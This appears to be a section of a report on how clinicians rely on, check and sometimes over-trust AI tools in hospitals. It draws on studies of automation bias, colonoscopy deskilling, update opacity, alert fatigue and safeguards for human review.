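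In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, doctors who saw no support for the AI in the citations kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a citation supported the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The citations may not explain the whole difference, because wrong answers that seem well supported may also be more tempting for other reasons.

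Other studies found less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and corrected a wrong one after correct advice in 29. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among those where it was wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where an analysis could not distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show what they would do with a wrong answer.

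The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A hospital therefore can't assume its doctors will catch 60% of errors, the rate used in the earlier three-tool chain example, without testing them on its own tools.

### Whether clinicians lose their skills

Clinicians may also become worse at working without AI, which would matter most when a hospital has to switch a model off. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious growths on the screen.

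*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the roughly three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the roughly three months after.

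| | Before AI | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The drop from 28.4% to 22.4% means that doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients examined without AI, with a plausible range of 16 to 105 fewer. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

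There are good reasons to doubt that this was a loss of skill. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggests that doctors may have been tired or rushed, and questions whether someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The detection rate with AI on was also lower than the original rate, though not significantly. A busier clinic or a different mix of patients could explain both falls.

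Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference well within chance. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

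The Norwegian study measured doctors' performance after they had stopped using AI, while the Polish one measured it on days without AI when they still used AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), is closer to the Polish design because only half the examination rooms had AI. Detection without AI did not decline between 2021 and 2023, although general improvement over those three years could have hidden a small loss.

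Budzyń and colleagues described their own work as hypothesis-generating in a reply to critics, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). That seems right, because loss of skill is plausible but these studies don't establish it.

### Reviewing the end of a chain

In most of these experiments, a clinician could compare one AI output with the case itself. Connected tools make this harder, because a reviewer may see only the last output. The doctor who signed the pneumonia patient's note saw a sentence about low oxygen, not the loose clip. A billing clerk who checked the diagnosis code against that note would find that they matched. Both could do their jobs properly and still miss the error. A group of agents can hide an error in a similar way if it gives a unanimous answer without showing how the agents reached it.

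Two tools can also seem to confirm each other when they share a source. Suppose 10% of patients like her have respiratory failure, and each tool reports it in 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. One report raises the probability from 10% to 50%. A second, independent report would raise it to 90%. But if both tools rely on the same oxygen sensor and always agree, the probability stays at 50% after the second report. The hospital can find such pairs on its dependency map and show the shared reading beside both outputs.

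### Update opacity

Retraining can also undermine what clinicians have learned about when to trust a tool. One part of this problem is what Hatherley calls update opacity, where even experts can't tell by inspecting a model why it gives a different output than an earlier version did for the same input.

Suppose a nurse has learned that a deterioration score of 40% in a pneumonia patient usually means trouble. After the model is retrained in spring, a patient with the same readings scores 25%. The nurse can't tell whether the new version corrected an overestimate or learned from patients who survived because they were treated early.

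Hatherley cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which updating an AI system sharply reduced the performance of the people working with it. Performance recovered as users learned how the new version behaved. Update opacity could slow this recovery, especially for users who knew the old version well. Tired users may also defer to the new version simply because it is newer.

One objection is that this is a double standard, since doctors change their minds and clinical guidelines change too. Hatherley accepts that unexplained changes cause trouble anywhere, citing the shifting advice on protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But a colleague who changes their mind can answer questions about it. A small update can also alter a model's outputs dramatically, and one model may influence millions of decisions. This reply is convincing when nobody can question the model, but weaker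 when the maker explains the update well.

Hatherley considers several remedies. A bi-factual explanation would show the nurse why the old version gave one patient 40% while the new one gave a similar patient 25%, whereas ordinary explanations cover only the current version. It would probably be an approximation, however, and a plausible but wrong one could make the nurse overconfident. Developers could also issue update cards, short notices that list changes in a model's performance, training data and known weaknesses. These take little work for a yearly update but are impractical for a model that changes every other day, and they may be too general to help with a particular patient.

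Making new versions more compatible with old ones would reduce surprises, but tends to limit how much an update can improve the model. Compatibility is also hard to measure for conditions such as sepsis, which has no universally agreed definition. Hatherley concludes that, until better remedies exist, a model simple enough for users to follow may often be the best choice. That could work for a deterioration score with a dozen inputs, but not for a tool that drafts notes. None of these remedies has evidence from a hospital to support it, so the hospital should ask staff whether they understand its notices.

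### Nurses' accounts of alerts

Too many unhelpful alerts can cause alert fatigue, in which staff gradually stop responding to them properly. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, told Scientific American that a wearable sensor called BioButton flagged changes in vital signs without saying what had changed. Nurses often noticed the sickest patients before the device did. UC Davis dropped it after a pilot of about a year, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

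Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. If a nurse received 12 alerts in a shift and each check took ten minutes, the six false ones would take an hour. Kaiser says it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its systems.

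Clinicians can be less free to override an alert than a hospital's policy suggests. At St. Rose Dominican, a senior nurse told Adam Hart, another nurse, to give intravenous fluids to a woman with very low blood pressure because an AI system had flagged sepsis. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and refused because the fluid could end up in her lungs. A doctor overheard the argument and prescribed a drug instead. The hospital declined to discuss the case.

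These are individual accounts, so they don't show how common such problems are. But Hart's objection succeeded partly because a doctor happened to be nearby. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggests that experts may feel safer agreeing with an AI than defending a mistaken decision to overrule it. A hospital could reduce that pressure by letting any nurse pause an order prompted by an alert until a doctor has examined the patient. It should also review a sample of overrides, because clinicians can be wrong too, as some who disagreed with CHARTwatch's alerts may have been.

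### When review lowers accuracy

If a model is more accurate than its reviewers, they may introduce more errors than they correct. Chanda and colleagues published counts from which we can calculate how often this happened.

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| AI wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

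The AI alone was right in 87.5% of cases, while the doctors who had seen its answers were right in 82.6%. The doctors avoided 31 of the AI's 92 errors (34%) but answered wrongly in 67 of the 644 cases it got right (10%). If those rates stayed the same, having doctors review the AI's answers would improve accuracy only when the AI was wrong in more than about 24% of cases.

Other trials have found similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* reports that in a 2026 randomised trial, doctors made better diagnoses when they used AI for either a first or a second opinion, but again had no clear advantage over AI alone.

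This is a serious argument against requiring a doctor to approve every output, especially for tasks where the reviewer and the model have the same information, such as a written case. In those trials, the facts in the case were presumably correct. On a ward, a nurse can see a loose sensor clip or a dialysis catheter that is missing from the model's input. Average accuracy also counts a minor mistake the same as a fatal one. Hospitals should therefore focus human review where staff can check something the model can't, and where a mistake would do the most harm.

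### Choosing safeguards

**Showing sources.** The dermatology study shows that doctors can do better with cited answers, although citations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone. A link from the draft note to the oxygen readings would probably help more than a link to a long guideline. Adding such links takes little work beyond tracking where each statement came from.

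**Showing disagreement.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this approach with 72 doctors who had training in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy, plus a rating and a coloured traffic light for each case based on the average judgement of three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

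The trial can't show which part of the display helped. The benefit may also be smaller in routine use, where far fewer than half of recommendations are likely to be wrong. The main drawback is having to run three more models for each case. All three could also give a green light to a false oxygen reading.

**Asking clinicians for their view before showing them the AI's** reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but doesn't eliminate it. The dermatologists and pathologists both recorded their own judgement first, and some still abandoned a correct one. This step also uses up much of the time the AI was meant to save, so it best suits infrequent, serious decisions such as withholding treatment.

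**Planting test cases.** A hospital can insert known errors into simulated work to measure how many its staff catch. The trials with planted errors show that this is practical, but they did not test whether regular exercises keep clinicians alert. Judging one person takes many cases, because a doctor who catches 8 of 10 errors could have a true catch rate from about 44% to 97%. The results are therefore more useful for judging a team or a screen design. The hospital also has to keep the false information out of real records.

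Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. This proposal is untested, and working without the AI could harm patients if the AI improves care. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. A trial at Zhou's hospital found no significant difference. Simulation avoids the risk to patients but takes staff time.

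**Limiting workload** may help clinicians catch errors, but the evidence is indirect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review that found people are more likely to skip checks under mental strain. In the pathology experiment, time pressure didn't make harmful deference more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. A doctor who spends four minutes checking each of 30 draft notes needs two hours. If the hospital doesn't provide that time, it shouldn't count the doctor's signature as a full check.

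Whichever safeguards a hospital chooses, it should measure both how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly change. It could give doctors simulated draft notes, some containing a false statement, and show half the doctors the original oxygen readings as well. If the doctors with the readings catch 16 of 20 false statements and the others catch 6 of 20, without changing more of the correct notes, the hospital should show the readings on the screen where doctors sign.
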